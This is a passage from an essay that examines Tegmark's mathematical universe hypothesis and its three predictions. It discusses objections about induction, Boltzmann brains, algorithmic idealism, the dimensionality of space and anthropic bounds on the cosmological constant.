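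A milder complaint is that some universes will contain miracles, such as water turning into wine. Tegmark points out that the known laws of physics already allow this, with a probability so small that we should never expect to see it. He doubts that miracles could be common in a structure regular enough for observers to evolve.

These replies show that Level IV excludes some things, but not that it excludes enough. Stoica (2015), in *And the math will set you free*, argues that any world free of contradictions matches some mathematical structure. We could in principle list every true statement about that world, and there would be a structure for which the same statements were true. Stoica thinks our universe is mathematical, but concludes that this hypothesis alone "doesn't make predictions at all". A universe that followed our laws until next Tuesday and then different ones would also match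 a structure, so we need the weights to say that we probably don't live in one like that.

### Can contradictory structures coexist?

Page calls the coexistence of all mathematical structures "logical nonsense". He argues that structures can contradict each other, so they can't all describe reality. For example, spacetime might exist according to one structure but not according to another. He thinks a single structure must describe everything.

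Tegmark answers that structures don't assert anything. If one contains a spacetime and another doesn't, they are two different universes. This seems right, since the structures would contradict each other only if both were supposed to describe the same thing. Similarly, there is no contradiction in one country having a coastline and another having none.

He adds that we can combine any two structures into a larger one with no relations between its two parts. An observer in either part would notice no difference, so all the structures could be combined into the single one Page wants. This works less well with the computable universe hypothesis, because the combination of all computable structures isn't computable. Combining structures also complicates the weights, because if structure A exists by itself, in a combination with B, and in another with C, its observers may be counted many times.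 Tegmark acknowledges that whether structures are separate or combined might matter if Level IV needs a measure.

### Is mathematics more than a language?

Jannes (2009), in *Some comments on "The Mathematical Universe"*, argues that a mathematical description can leave out physical facts. He compares two oscillators that each move along a line. One is harmonic, like an ideal spring, and the other is anharmonic, meaning that its force isn't proportional to the stretch. With a suitable choice of variables, the same equations describe both completely. Jannes concludes that the physical difference between them isn't in the mathematics.

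Tegmark could reply that the change of variables discards the oscillator's relation to everything around it. We tell the two systems apart by comparing their positions with a ruler, and a structure that contained the ruler would include the difference. Jannes also notes that the trick generally fails for oscillators that move in two or more dimensions, because the mathematics already contains the difference. The example therefore shows that describing one object in isolation can leave something out, but not that a description of the whole world would.

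Jannes also argues that mathematics is at least partly a human construction. Tegmark says that a complete description of reality should make sense to aliens or supercomputers, but Jannes points out that we already know many intelligent non-humans. Chimpanzees can learn to add with digits, and one parrot reportedly has something like the concept of zero, but no animal we know of has gone much further. This is weak evidence that humans constructed mathematics, because animals don't understand chemistry either, and the chemical elements exist independently of us.

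Tegmark predicts that physicists will keep finding mathematical regularities in nature, and says this makes his view testable. Jannes's most important objection is that we should expect the same if mathematics is just a very flexible language. People use differential equations to model economies and populations, but hardly anyone thinks economies and populations are fundamentally mathematical objects. Jannes also says that a structure can exist mathematically without a corresponding physical universe. Aaronson makes a similar distinction in *This review of Max Tegmark's book also occurs infinitely often*. He has no objection to the claim that our world matches a mathematical structure with simple laws, and says that accepting it only makes you "ready for freshman science class". The claim that every other structure exists too goes much further, and the success of mathematics in physics doesn't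 support it.

### Has anyone tested it?

No observation seems to have tested the first prediction. Tegmark wrote in 2003 that physicists would either find a structure that matches our universe or reach a limit to the usefulness of mathematics, in which case they would have to abandon Level IV. But finding the structure would not show that any others exist. And failing to find it would not show that no such structure exists, because its description might be too long for us to discover or even to store.

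He also says that convincingly demonstrating true randomness in the laws of physics would refute the idea that the world is a mathematical structure. It is hard to see what could demonstrate such randomness, since quantum measurements would look random to observers even if many-worlds were correct.

We can test a collection of structures only together with a set of weights, much as Srednicki and Hartle test a theory together with an assumption about typicality. The simplicity of our laws is strong evidence against Level IV with equal weights, unless nearly all the complicated structures lack observers. It fits much better with weights that favour short descriptions. But physicists knew that the laws were simple before anyone proposed those weights, and someone who believes in only one universe can also expect it to be simple.

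For a real test, we would have to choose a code in advance, work out which structures with observers have the shortest descriptions, and check whether the laws physicists later discover are about as simple as we would expect from those structures. We would also need a way to tell which structures contain observers. In 1997, Tegmark wrote that nobody had yet found even one structure that they were confident might contain observers.

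## The second prediction: our future is generic

Tegmark's second prediction is that our future observations will be the most generic ones consistent with our past observations. This means you should expect to see the kind of thing that most of your copies, counted by weight, will see next.

The prediction is about kinds of outcomes because individual outcomes can all be rare. If you toss a fair coin 100 times, every exact sequence of heads and tails has the same tiny weight, so none is generic. But about 96% of the weight belongs to sequences with 40 to 60 heads, so in a generic future the number of heads you get will be in that range.

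When all your copies live under the same laws, the prediction gives ordinary forecasts. If you see dark clouds, your copies in distant regions of space see the same clouds, but the air above them differs in ways they can't see. If the laws of physics lead to rain for 70% of them, you should be 70% confident of rain. Weather forecasters do much the same when they run a computer model many times from slightly different starting conditions and count the runs that end in rain, except that the different outcomes really happen if the Level I multiverse exists.

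Srednicki and Hartle call a theory predictive if, given our past data, it makes some particular future data very likely. If the theory implies several copies of us, whether it is predictive also depends on how likely we are to be each copy. Giving each copy equal credence works well in the weather example, but much less well when the copies live under different laws, as they can at Level IV.

### Every possible tomorrow

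Tegmark writes that an empty desk will probably stay empty for the next second "rather than, say, turn into an elephant". He thinks observers can exist only in structures where they can make predictions like this. But for observers to exist now, a structure only needs to have been predictable so far. Other structures match ours up to this moment, but in them an elephant appears on the desk in the next second.

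The blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues that Tegmark's view therefore destroys induction, the practice of drawing conclusions about the future from the past. Infinitely many structures are just like our world until a second from now, when they turn into jello or a pile of beans, and we have no reason to think we aren't in one of them. Scott Alexander quotes and answers this objection in *Highlights From The Comments On Tegmark's Mathematical Universe*.

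If every continuation counts equally, we can prove that the past tells us nothing. Write a history as a string of n bits, one for each yes-or-no observation, and suppose that every such string exists exactly once. You have seen the first m bits. The other n − m bits can each be 0 or 1, so 2^(n−m) strings fit your past. If we also require the next bit to be 1, there are n − m − 1 bits left to choose, and 2^(n−m−1) strings fit. The probability that the next bit is 1 is therefore

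2^(n−m−1) / 2^(n−m) = 1/2

This calculation doesn't depend on the pattern of the first m bits. Even if you have seen a million 1s in a row, the next bit is as likely to be 0 as 1. The generic future is therefore noise, and only one of the 1,024 possible sequences for the next ten bits continues the run of 1s.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) proves the same thing for rules that turn one number into another. Suppose an unknown rule turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range, and you learn that it turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. Of the 19^16 rules that fit these facts, exactly 19^15 give each of the 19 possible answers for 0, including 0, which you would probably guess. For example, the rule x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), where we keep only the remainder after dividing by 19, fits all three facts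 but turns 0 into 9.

The fact that simple guesses have usually worked before doesn't justify relying on them now. Ebtekar and colleagues treat each earlier problem as one more piece of data, so the proof applies again. They also imagine creatures that each follow a fixed rule and die if it gives a wrong answer. If every rule is equally common at the start, the creatures that survive three tests will do no better than chance on the fourth.

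Every orderly second we experience is therefore strong evidence against equal weights. *Is the Multiverse Hypothesis capable of explaining the Fine Tuning* (2011) proposes a similar test. If our future observations are not the most general ones our past allows, we live in a universe with especially simple laws, and Tegmark's prediction is false. This inference holds if "general" means common when all structures count equally, but Tegmark can choose other weights.

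### The price of a departure

If a structure with an n-bit description has a weight of 2^(-n), breaking the known laws greatly reduces a structure's weight. Suppose a program that follows the laws forever has 1,000 bits. Another program follows them until now and then prints ten different bits. It needs the same 1,000 bits, ten more for the new output, and some to specify when to stop following the laws. Twenty bits are enough to specify one of about a million moments. The total is 1,030 bits, so this program's weight is smaller by a factor of 2^30, or about a billion. There are 1,023 such programs, one for each ten-bit continuation that breaks the laws, and together they have about a millionth of the lawful program's weight.

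Describing a particular choice of the ten new bits takes a longer program, which gets less weight, but there are enough possible choices to cancel this out. The orderly future is still favoured because a program for a disorderly one must also specify when the laws stop, which makes it longer. Ray Solomonoff generalised this idea in the 1960s by combining the predictions of all possible programs, giving shorter ones more weight. If a computable process generates the data, the combined predictions eventually become accurate, although no computer could calculate them exactly.

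Bentham's Bulldog argues that such weights make no sense when there are infinitely many people of each kind. Suppose there are infinitely many galaxies, each with ten billion people who have correct beliefs about their world and one person who is deceived. By moving people around, we could put 100 trillion deceived people in every galaxy and still have ten billion undeceived people in each. The two groups are the same size in the mathematical sense that we can pair up their members one to one, so it seems you should never be confident that you aren't deceived.

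Alexander replies that by this reasoning, you would have a one in two chance of being the tallest person in your world, because across infinitely many worlds there are as many tallest people as other people. The same goes for the richest, the ugliest and so on. Holding none of ten such titles would be about a one in a thousand coincidence. He concludes that anyone who believes in infinitely many observers needs a measure anyway. This seems right, but it doesn't show that the measure should favour simplicity, since counting people inside a growing sphere would also make tallest people rare.

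Complexity weights are therefore an assumption, and we can change them by choosing a different code. The choice of general-purpose computer matters less as data accumulate, but for any fixed amount of data, some computer will give whatever predictions we like. Ebtekar and colleagues propose favouring programs that are short given the information we already have.

People who believe in a single universe need an assumption too, because the proof about bit strings also applies to someone who thinks only one string is real and doesn't know which. So the problem of induction isn't an objection to Tegmark in particular. But someone who believes in one universe can say that the world in which the desk turns into an elephant probably doesn't exist. Tegmark has to say that it does exist, that someone in it has all your memories, and that this person counts for less than you might think.

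Elga's indifference principle allows weighting structures by simplicity if separate structures are separate possible worlds, because the principle applies only to observers in the same world. But if a single structure with simple laws contains both orderly and disorderly futures for people with your memories, this weighting doesn't favor the orderly futures over the disorderly ones.

### Observers made by chance

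Boltzmann brains create this situation. A Boltzmann brain is an observer that forms when particles happen to come together in the right arrangement, and it has memories of a past that never happened. It is named after the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, who suggested in the 1890s that the universe might be in thermal equilibrium, its most disordered state, and that our part of it might be a rare fluctuation into order. In 1931 Arthur Eddington pointed out that small fluctuations are much more common than large ones, so under Boltzmann's hypothesis we should expect to see only as much order as our existence requires. In the extreme case, that is a single brain surrounded by disorder.

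The physicist Sean Carroll estimates the numbers in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*. The probability of a fluctuation falls exponentially with the amount by which it lowers entropy, a measure of disorder. In a universe with accelerating expansion, empty space has a very low but nonzero temperature. Making a brain out of such cold radiation lowers the entropy by roughly the energy of the brain's mass divided by this temperature, which is about 10^66 in suitable units. Brains therefore form at a rate of about e^(-10^66), a number so small that it hardly matters whether we mean per second or per billion years. Carroll compares two universes of the same size as the part we can observe:

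| | Short-lived universe | Long-lived universe |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | About 10^18 seconds | About e^(10^122) seconds |
| Ordinary observers | 10^11 to 10^124 | 10^11 to 10^124 |
| Boltzmann brains | Practically none | About e^(10^122) |

On a planet with a sun, evolution is much more likely to produce a brain than a random fluctuation is, but only because the early universe was extremely orderly. In a universe at equilibrium, a fluctuation that produced a whole biosphere would be far rarer than one that produced only a brain.

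Our own universe may be the long-lived kind, since its expansion accelerates forever in the standard cosmological model. The problem therefore doesn't depend on a multiverse. But Carroll and two colleagues have argued that empty space eventually settles into a quantum state in which nothing changes and no brains form. Their argument depends on disputed questions about what it means for something to happen in a quantum state. Space could also decay into a different form before many brains appear. The decay would have to be fairly fast, but the chance of it reaching the Earth in a given century could still be as low as one in 100 million.

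Shimon (2025), in *Disentangling the Cosmic/Comoving Duality*, describes the same universe in units where space keeps its size and particles get heavier. In this description, ordinary observers greatly outnumber Boltzmann brains. But Shimon treats it as observationally equivalent to the usual description, in which space expands, and it is hard to see how a change of units could change the number of brains.

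### Waiting a second

Suppose we live in a universe with vast numbers of Boltzmann brains. Most of them have jumbled experiences, but there are so many that those with exactly your memories greatly outnumber the ordinary people with your memories. If you are equally likely to be any observer with your memories, you are almost certainly a Boltzmann brain, and if you perceive anything a second from now, it will probably be your surroundings falling apart.

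Waiting a second and noticing that nothing has happened may not show that you are an ordinary observer. In a conversation Carroll imagines, one scientist claims to be ordinary because the microwave background is still there after a second. The other replies that most people who remember making this check are also fluctuations, since the memory of an uneventful second can form by chance as easily as any other.

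Suppose one ordinary person and a million Boltzmann brains have your memories. Of the brains, 999,000 vanish before they perceive anything else, 990 see their surroundings disintegrate, and ten happen to have a normal second. Counting the ordinary person, 1,001 observers perceive something more, and 11 of them have a normal second. Tegmark's formula therefore gives a probability of about 1% for a normal second.

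Suppose you have had a normal second. If you update on this, you are one of those 11, and your credence in being the ordinary person rises from about one in a million to one in eleven. After a few more normal seconds, you could be almost certain that you are the ordinary person. But Tegmark's formula counts everyone with your present memories again, including roughly a million other Boltzmann brains that have only just formed and falsely remember that second. Your credence therefore goes back to about one in a million, and the same happens however long you wait.

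You could still object that the fraction rule has failed many times, since it kept predicting that you would dissolve and you survived. If you trust your memory of those failures, they are excellent evidence against the combination of this cosmology and the fraction rule. You could doubt your memory instead, but then you can't trust your reasons for believing the cosmology either.

### A theory that undermines its own evidence

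Carroll bases his argument against such cosmologies on the second possibility. We use telescopes and textbooks to arrive at a cosmology, and calculate from it that we are probably Boltzmann brains. But a Boltzmann brain's memories of telescopes and textbooks have no connection with the outside world, so if the conclusion is right, we had no good reason to accept the cosmology. Carroll calls such theories "cognitively unstable", meaning that they "cannot simultaneously be true and justifiably believed".

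He doesn't think we have evidence that we aren't Boltzmann brains, because any such evidence could also have formed by chance. Instead, he proposes giving these theories a prior of zero or nearly zero, partly on the pragmatic ground that we couldn't do science if we took them seriously. Cosmologists should then change any model that leads to them. He rejects the simpler solution of keeping the model and assuming that we are among its ordinary observers, because that would give some observers more weight for having accurate memories, which no observer can check.

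The weak point is the step from "we couldn't justifiably believe it" to "we should assume it is false". If a woman takes a pill and then reads on the bottle that it makes people misread labels, she can't use the label to become confident that she has misread it. But she also shouldn't assign zero prior probability to such pills existing. Carroll admits that a cognitively unstable theory could be true. His rule may be sensible for choosing which theories to work on, but it isn't evidence about how long the universe will last.

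Page (2017), in *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay*, agrees that these theories are unstable but thinks ordinary Bayesian reasoning is enough to reject them. If most observations in a universe belong to brains with jumbled experiences, then under his normalization principle an orderly observation like ours gets a very low probability, and we can reject the theory as we would any other that fits the data badly. This argument needs no special rule about instability, but it requires us to compare ourselves with observers whose experiences are nothing like ours. Carroll considers that comparison presumptuous, for the same reason as in Hartle and Srednicki's example of the Jovians.

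Other critics reject the argument that we are Boltzmann brains, rather than the cosmology. Rovelli and Wolpert (2024), in *Why you do not need to worry about the standard argument*, point out that the argument uses our records of the past to establish the laws of physics, then concludes that those records are wrong. They attribute this contradiction to using only part of our evidence. Norton (2022), in *You are not a Boltzmann Brain*, objects that the hypothesis lacks the physical foundation of Boltzmann's original arguments. If these critics are right, we have no reason to think we are Boltzmann brains, but cosmologists also lose Carroll's reason for rejecting models that contain them. Jones and Müller (2024), in *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations*, also separate the question of what we are from the question of whether the models are acceptable,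 but they think the models remain under threat even if we can reassure ourselves that we are ordinary observers.

Philosophers have also attacked the step from numbers of observers to credences. Dogramaci appeals to the principle that we should use all our evidence. Most birds can fly, but if you know that a bird is a penguin, you shouldn't conclude that it probably can. Similarly, he thinks, we know more about ourselves than that we are observers, and most observers who fit the fuller description are not Boltzmann brains. This argument works against brains with different memories, but it seems to work against exact duplicates only if our evidence includes something beyond what we remember and perceive, as in the theories Weatherson mentioned in his reply to Elga.

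In *Why I Am Not A Boltzmann Brain*, Dogramaci and Schoenfield (2024) go further, arguing that even if your total evidence confirms that you have "zillions" of Boltzmann duplicates, it doesn't confirm that you are one. They also argue that the indifference principle leads to absurd constraints on how confident we can be in some scientific theories.

Elga, who proposed that principle, accepts that it leads to a crazy-sounding result. In *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability*, he discusses the worry that a person would keep switching between believing the cosmology and doubting the evidence for it, and argues that this instability is an illusion. This is plausible, because someone who starts with a prior for every combination of universe and location, and conditions once on all her experiences, gets a single set of credences, and nothing in the calculation makes her go back and forth.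 She might still end up with an uncomfortably high credence in being a Boltzmann brain, which is a separate problem from instability.

### Induction instead of counting

McQueen and Müller (2026), in *Realism about the external world*, debate a more radical solution called algorithmic idealism, which Müller defends and McQueen criticises. On this view, you are a pattern of information, or "self state", that includes your experiences and unconscious memories. An ordinary brain and a Boltzmann brain can both represent this pattern, but you aren't located in either, so there is no fact about which physical copy you are. Müller compares asking which one you are to asking whether the number five is the fingers on your left hand or your right.

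In the simplest version of the theory, a self state is a finite string of bits, x, and at each step you gain another bit, b. The chance of each bit is

P(b|x) = P(xb) / P(x)

where xb is the string x followed by b. If P(x) is 0.08 and P(x1) is 0.06, for example, the chance that the next bit is 1 is 3/4. To define P, imagine feeding random coin tosses into a general-purpose computer that prints bits one at a time and never erases them. Apart from an adjustment for programs that print nothing more, P(x) is the probability that the output begins with x. A short program is more likely to come up by chance than a long one, so strings that follow a simple pattern have higher probabilities. This is Solomonoff's method of prediction, but Müller uses it as a law of nature. The probabilities are objective chances of what you will experience, and no actual computer has to exist.

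The theory implies that you will probably seem to live in an external world, even though it doesn't assume one. If the shortest program that simulates your experiences in some world has K bits, there is a chance of at least 2^(-K) that your experiences will follow that world's probabilities more and more closely. Simple worlds are therefore the most likely.

For someone with your memories, continuations in which life goes on as usual have a much higher total probability than those in which everything disintegrates. The number of Boltzmann brains doesn't affect this, because it doesn't appear in the formula. Müller concludes that we should always put induction before counting, and that cosmologists can't reject a model because it contains too many Boltzmann brains. *Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024) is more cautious. It agrees that on this theory you shouldn't bet on a Boltzmann brain's future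 just because such brains are numerous, but says it is too strong to claim that the theory has eliminated the problem for cosmology as a whole.

McQueen first objects that it isn't clear what the chances are chances of. They could be chances that a self, rather like a soul, moves from one state to the next. But if a relative's self made an unlikely jump into a Boltzmann brain's future while you were talking, you would still see your relative in front of you, apparently without a self. Alternatively, a self could just be a series of connected states, as the philosopher Derek Parfit thought. In Parfit's version, continuity in space and time connects the states, but Müller's self states aren't in space or time.

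Müller replies that the theory needs no selves, only self states. Suppose Alice splits in two n times, producing 2^n people. All of them are conscious, and nothing jumps into one and leaves the others empty. The theory gives Alice a chance of finding herself in each later state, but there is no fact about the world that determines which one "really" happened to her. He adds that quantum mechanics works well although nobody agrees on what its probabilities mean. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because physicists can repeat a quantum experiment and compare results, which generally isn't possible with Müller's private chances. Both accept that this part of the theory needs more work.

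McQueen's second objection is about what a self state contains. In an example from Müller's earlier work, an insect walking towards the edge of a table doesn't know it is about to fall, but its nervous system may contain enough information to predict the fall. A Boltzmann brain could likewise contain unconscious signs of the chaos around it, and the theory would then predict that it will probably disintegrate. McQueen thinks leaving such information out of the self state would be an arbitrary way to save the theory.

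Müller answers that nearly all Boltzmann brains contain no such information. A fluctuation that produces a brain most likely leaves everything else as disordered as possible, so the brain and its surroundings are practically unrelated. The shortest way to describe what the brain will perceive next is then to list it bit by bit, which gives it a low probability. He accepts that a few brains could be exceptions and that the theory still has to explain how people should make predictions when they don't know their whole self state.

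This is a good answer to the objection, but it isn't an independent reason to accept the transition rule. A Boltzmann brain with your exact self state will still fall apart, and an onlooker could watch it happen, but according to the theory, the person with that self state should expect a normal second. Müller accepts that what an observer should expect can differ from what others will see happen to that observer, and calls such cases "probabilistic zombies". He avoids the Boltzmann brain problem by giving up the usual connection between what happens to your brain and what happens to you.

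### A problem for every cosmology?

Ebtekar and colleagues agree with Müller that Boltzmann brains are no reason to reject a cosmology, but they don't rely on idealism. They argue that the Boltzmann brain problem is a form of the problem identified in the proof about equal weights. Someone who gives every sequence of observations the same probability will expect all order to disappear immediately, even in a universe without Boltzmann brains.

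They then give this person more and more help. First, suppose she knows the laws of physics without having learned them from records, so Rovelli and Wolpert's complaint about unreliable records doesn't apply. If she gives equal probability to every possible state of the universe, she will believe that it is almost certainly in equilibrium, because nearly all states are. By the second law of thermodynamics, her uncertainty can't decrease, so she will go on believing this.

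She can't rely on looking around to learn about her surroundings. To record their state e in a memory whose state is m, she would have to replace the pair (m, e) with (e, e). This erases m, and the laws of physics don't allow an isolated system to erase information. If the memory starts out blank, she can change (0, e) into (e, e) without erasing anything, but she has no reason to think that any memory is blank. Choosing the laws of physics herself wouldn't help, as long as they obeyed the second law of thermodynamics.

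Finally, suppose she has a gigabyte of memory that she knows is mostly blank. She can record some observations, but her beliefs can never be more than a gigabyte of information away from complete disorder. In physical units, this is less than 10^-13 joules per kelvin, far too little to support a belief in stars and planets. She needs a prior that lets her draw large conclusions from small amounts of data, such as one that favours short programs. Ebtekar and colleagues say that with such a prior, even observers who know their universe is full of Boltzmann brains will consider themselves ordinary.

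We can see roughly why by counting the bits it takes to pick out an observer. Even if there are 10^124 ordinary observers, 412 bits are enough to specify any one of them. The Boltzmann brains' memories are close to random, so if your memories take up 10^11 bits, as in Neal's estimate, only about one brain in 2^(10^11) will match them. If we weight each observer by the length of the shortest description that picks them out, all the matching brains together get a weight of about 2^(-10^11), while an ordinary observer gets at least 2^(-412).

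This would solve the problem, but unlike a preference for simple laws, it gives different weights to observers in the same world who can't tell themselves apart, which Elga's principle forbids. Ebtekar and colleagues have shown that everyone needs some assumption to learn from experience, whatever the cosmology, but not that everyone needs this one. A person who prefers simple laws and counts copies equally can learn normally in a short-lived universe but not in one full of Boltzmann brains, so the choice of cosmology still matters for her.

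### Copies with no next perception

Tegmark's formula excludes observers with no later perceptions, so in the example with a million Boltzmann brains it left out the 999,000 that vanished at once. If all million had vanished, it would have given a normal second a probability of 1, even though only about one observer in a million would have experienced one. So only brains that last long enough to notice their surroundings can lower the predicted probability of a normal second.

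Müller's theory includes a similar step. After printing x, the imaginary computer might print 0, print 1, or never print again. Suppose the probabilities are 20%, 10% and 70%. Müller discards the 70% and rescales the rest, so that 0 gets 2/3 and 1 gets 1/3. He assumes that every self state has a successor, so his theory cannot represent the possibility that your experience ends.

Rescaling is harmless if we only want to know what the survivors will perceive, but it can badly mislead decisions. Suppose 100 copies of a patient are about to have the same operation. Ninety will die under anaesthetic, nine will wake up cured and one will wake up still ill. The formula counts only the ten survivors, so it gives a 90% probability of waking up cured. If the patient took this for the chance of a successful operation, she would agree to one that kills nine people in ten. To decide sensibly, she has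 to count death as an outcome, although nobody will perceive it. The same applies to people who reach the end of time described by Bousso and colleagues.

Where we rescale also affects what survivors can learn. Imagine that a drug is either harmless or kills 99% of those who take it, and you take it and feel fine. Ordinarily, this would favour the harmless theory by 100 to one. If we rescale within each theory, feeling fine has a probability of 1 under both, so your survival isn't evidence for either. Tegmark's formula avoids this mistake if both possibilities exist as structures with equal weights and equal numbers of your copies. It adds up the observers in all structures before dividing, so it counts 100 survivors in the harmless structure for every one in the deadly structure.

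The formula also depends on how far ahead we look. It gives the probability of what an observer will perceive after a fixed time Δt, so it leaves out anyone in dreamless sleep at that moment, just as it leaves out the dead. If half the patients who will recover are still unconscious after an hour, the one-hour forecast leaves them out and the one-day forecast includes them. We could instead predict each observer's next perception, however long it takes to arrive. But then a copy who will wake after a billion years counts as much as one who will wake tomorrow, and in a universe that lasts long enough, a chance fluctuation could eventually produce someone who remembers being any of the dead. Whether that person would be a successor of the one who died is a question about personal identity. In Tegmark's formula, the answer would enter through the branching factor P(j₁|i, j₀), which he doesn't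 specify.

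## The third prediction: our past is generic

Tegmark's third prediction is that our past observations are the most generic ones consistent with our existence. If you assume only that you are an observer, your world should be typical of the worlds that contain observers. This applies to the strengths of the forces, the number of dimensions and even the kind of star we orbit.

Our world can still be very unusual among worlds in general, as long as its unusual features are ones that observers need. Tegmark gives the example of the strong nuclear force, which holds atomic nuclei together. If it were 4% stronger, pairs of protons would stick together and the Sun would immediately explode. Nobody could observe such a world from here, so by the weak anthropic principle we shouldn't be surprised that ours is different.

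Fine-tuning that observers don't need would count against the prediction. Suppose observers can exist whenever some constant is between 0 and 100, and every value in this range is equally common among them. If we measured 40, there would be nothing to explain. If we measured 0.001, that would be strong evidence against this ensemble, because only one observer in 100,000 would see a value that small. Tegmark overstates the point when he writes that any clear case of unnecessary fine-tuning would "immediately rule out" his theory, because the result also depends on the weights. If structures with short descriptions get more weight, a constant of exactly zero might be common even though observers could live with other values.

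The prediction also depends on how much we include in "our existence". Tegmark says he has no right to be surprised that his grandparents met, since he wouldn't exist otherwise. But if we took for granted everything that led to one particular person, hardly any observation could surprise us, and we couldn't test the prediction. To test it, we have to take for granted only that a fairly wide class of observers exists.

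### Three dimensions of space

The equations of general relativity work equally well with any number of space dimensions. Tegmark accepts that our three dimensions would refute his theory if observers could live just as well in four or seventeen. In *On the dimensionality of spacetime*, he argues that they probably can't, using a result that the physicist Paul Ehrenfest published in 1917.

Gravity weakens with distance because it spreads out. In three dimensions it spreads over the surface of a sphere, so its strength falls with the square of the distance. In four dimensions it falls with the cube, and in five with the fourth power. A planet stays in a circular orbit because its sideways motion balances gravity. If something nudges the planet inwards, it speeds up, and its tendency to fly outwards grows as the inverse cube of the distance in any number of dimensions.

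If the planet moves to half its original distance, its outward tendency becomes eight times as strong. In three dimensions, gravity becomes only four times as strong, so the planet moves back out and the orbit is stable. In four dimensions, gravity also becomes eight times as strong, and nothing pushes the planet back. In five dimensions, gravity becomes 16 times as strong, and the planet falls into its star. Similarly, in more than three dimensions, a hydrogen atom has no lowest energy level, so its electron could keep falling and releasing energy without limit.

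In worlds with fewer than three dimensions of space, general relativity produces no gravitational attraction, and in two dimensions two nerves could not cross. Tegmark only conjectures that such worlds are too simple for observers. He argues separately that observers need exactly one dimension of time. With none, or with two or more, an observer could not use measurements of her surroundings to predict anything, because the slightest measurement error could make the error in the prediction infinite.

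The argument about orbits has critics. According to *Why Observable Space Is Solely Three Dimensional* (2015), the philosopher Craig Callender thinks nobody has come close to showing that stable orbits are possible only in three dimensions. The paper responds with a different calculation, in which orbiting bodies have no binding energy in higher dimensions. *Life and space dimensionality* (2016) warns that some newer results on hydrogen atoms differ qualitatively from the older ones. Tegmark himself says that quantum corrections at short distances might allow stable structures in four dimensions. He claims only that it is "far from obvious" that any other combination of dimensions permits observers, and that critics should have to show that one does.

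The argument also keeps the other laws of physics fixed. That is reasonable for string theory, where the same basic laws may produce regions with different numbers of large dimensions, but less reasonable at Level IV, where the laws vary too. A structure with four spatial dimensions in which gravity followed an inverse-square law would have stable orbits, and Tegmark would have to show that such structures have little weight or fail in some other way.

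### Explaining what we already know

Everyone knew that space has three dimensions before anyone made this argument, so the argument can explain the number but not predict it. To explain a known value, we set it aside and ask how common it is among otherwise similar observers, as Garriga and Vilenkin do.

According to *Anthropic Reasoning and Quantum Cosmology*, this kind of explanation works only if a theory allows a wide range of values for a constant but nearly all observers are in a small part of that range. If the theory allows only one value, our existence adds nothing to the explanation. If observers are spread over the whole range, we still don't know why we see the value we do. The explanation therefore always needs a theory of how the constant varies.

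The case physicists have worked out in most detail is the cosmological constant, Λ, the energy of empty space. Known physics suggests it should be more than 10^60 times larger than it is. Janssen compares the measured value, relative to the natural density in quantum gravity, to a dart that lands 10^-120 centimetres from the centre of the board.

### Weinberg's bound

In 1987, when nobody knew whether Λ was zero, the physicist Steven Weinberg asked how large it could be without preventing galaxies from forming. Gravity pulls matter together into galaxies, but a large positive Λ drives it apart too quickly. A large negative one makes the whole universe collapse too soon. *Qualitative Analysis of Cosmological Models Using Dynamical System Perspective* (2026) writes the upper limit as

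ρ_Λ ≲ ρ_m(t_gal)

where ρ_Λ is the energy density of empty space and ρ_m(t_gal) is the density of matter when galaxies formed.

Suppose galaxies formed when distances were a fifth of what they are now. Matter was then 5³ = 125 times as dense. The constant that astronomers eventually measured is about 2.2 times the present density of matter, so this limit is nearly 60 times the measured value. That is close for a quantity that could have been 10^60 times larger.

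But zero also satisfies the limit. To say what value we should expect, we need to know how common each value is across the multiverse. Weinberg argued for a flat prior, meaning that all values should be about equally common within the narrow range where galaxies can form. *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* (2025) explains that zero isn't special in the underlying physics, and that any smooth curve looks flat over a small enough range. If observers were equally numerous for every value up to the limit and absent above it, fewer than 2% of them would see a constant as small as ours.

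### How many observers see a smaller constant

The number of galaxies falls gradually instead of staying the same up to the limit and then dropping to zero, which makes our value less unusual. Garriga and Vilenkin assume that the number of observers is proportional to the fraction of matter that ends up in objects at least as massive as a typical galaxy.

Galaxies grow from slight differences in density in the early universe. The differences follow a bell curve, and a region collapses into a galaxy only if it starts out dense enough. The contrast between dense and sparse regions grows roughly in proportion to the size of the universe until Λ takes over and stops it. Matter thins out with the cube of that size, so if Λ is eight times larger, growth stops when the universe is half as big. Regions then need twice as much initial contrast to collapse. The required contrast therefore grows with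 the cube root of Λ, and the fraction of matter that collapses is the area in the tails of the bell curve beyond that point. Multiplying by the flat prior gives the probability density

P(Λ) = (√π / Λ₁) × erfc[(Λ/Λ₁)^(1/3)]

The function erfc gives the area in the tails. It equals 1 at zero and falls quickly towards 0. Λ₁ depends on the density of matter and on how uneven it was, and with the observed values it is about three times our cosmological constant. Adding up the density from zero to any given value gives the share of observers who see a constant smaller than that value:

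| Constant, compared with ours | Matter that ends up in galaxies | Observers who see a smaller constant |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 33% | 28% |
| 3 times | 16% | 54% |
| 10 times | 3.5% | 86% |
| 100 times | 0.0005% | More than 99.9% |

The median observer sees a constant about 2.6 times ours. By this calculation our value is thoroughly ordinary, as the third prediction requires.

### A forecast from the 1990s

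Garriga and Vilenkin also ask what someone could have predicted in the mid-1990s, when astronomers knew only that Λ was at most about four times the density of matter. They assume that all values in this range were equally likely. The chance that Λ was below 0.2 times the density of matter was then 0.2/4, or 5%, so someone could have predicted with 95% confidence that it was above that limit. In 1998 astronomers discovered that the universe's expansion is accelerating, and Λ turned out to be well above the limit.

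The flat curve is a rough approximation. Their full formula gives more probability to small values, and using it over the same range raises the 5% to about 10%. The forecast would still have succeeded, and someone who expected Λ to be exactly zero would have been wrong.

However, the forecast doesn't need a multiverse. Suppose a physicist thinks there is only one universe and that all values of Λ were equally likely. She also knows that Λ is at most four times the density of matter, so her probability is flat over the same range and she makes the same forecast. Her probability density at the value astronomers found is slightly higher than that of the full multiverse formula, so the success of the forecast is no reason to prefer the multiverse to her theory.

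### Where a factor of 10^60 comes from

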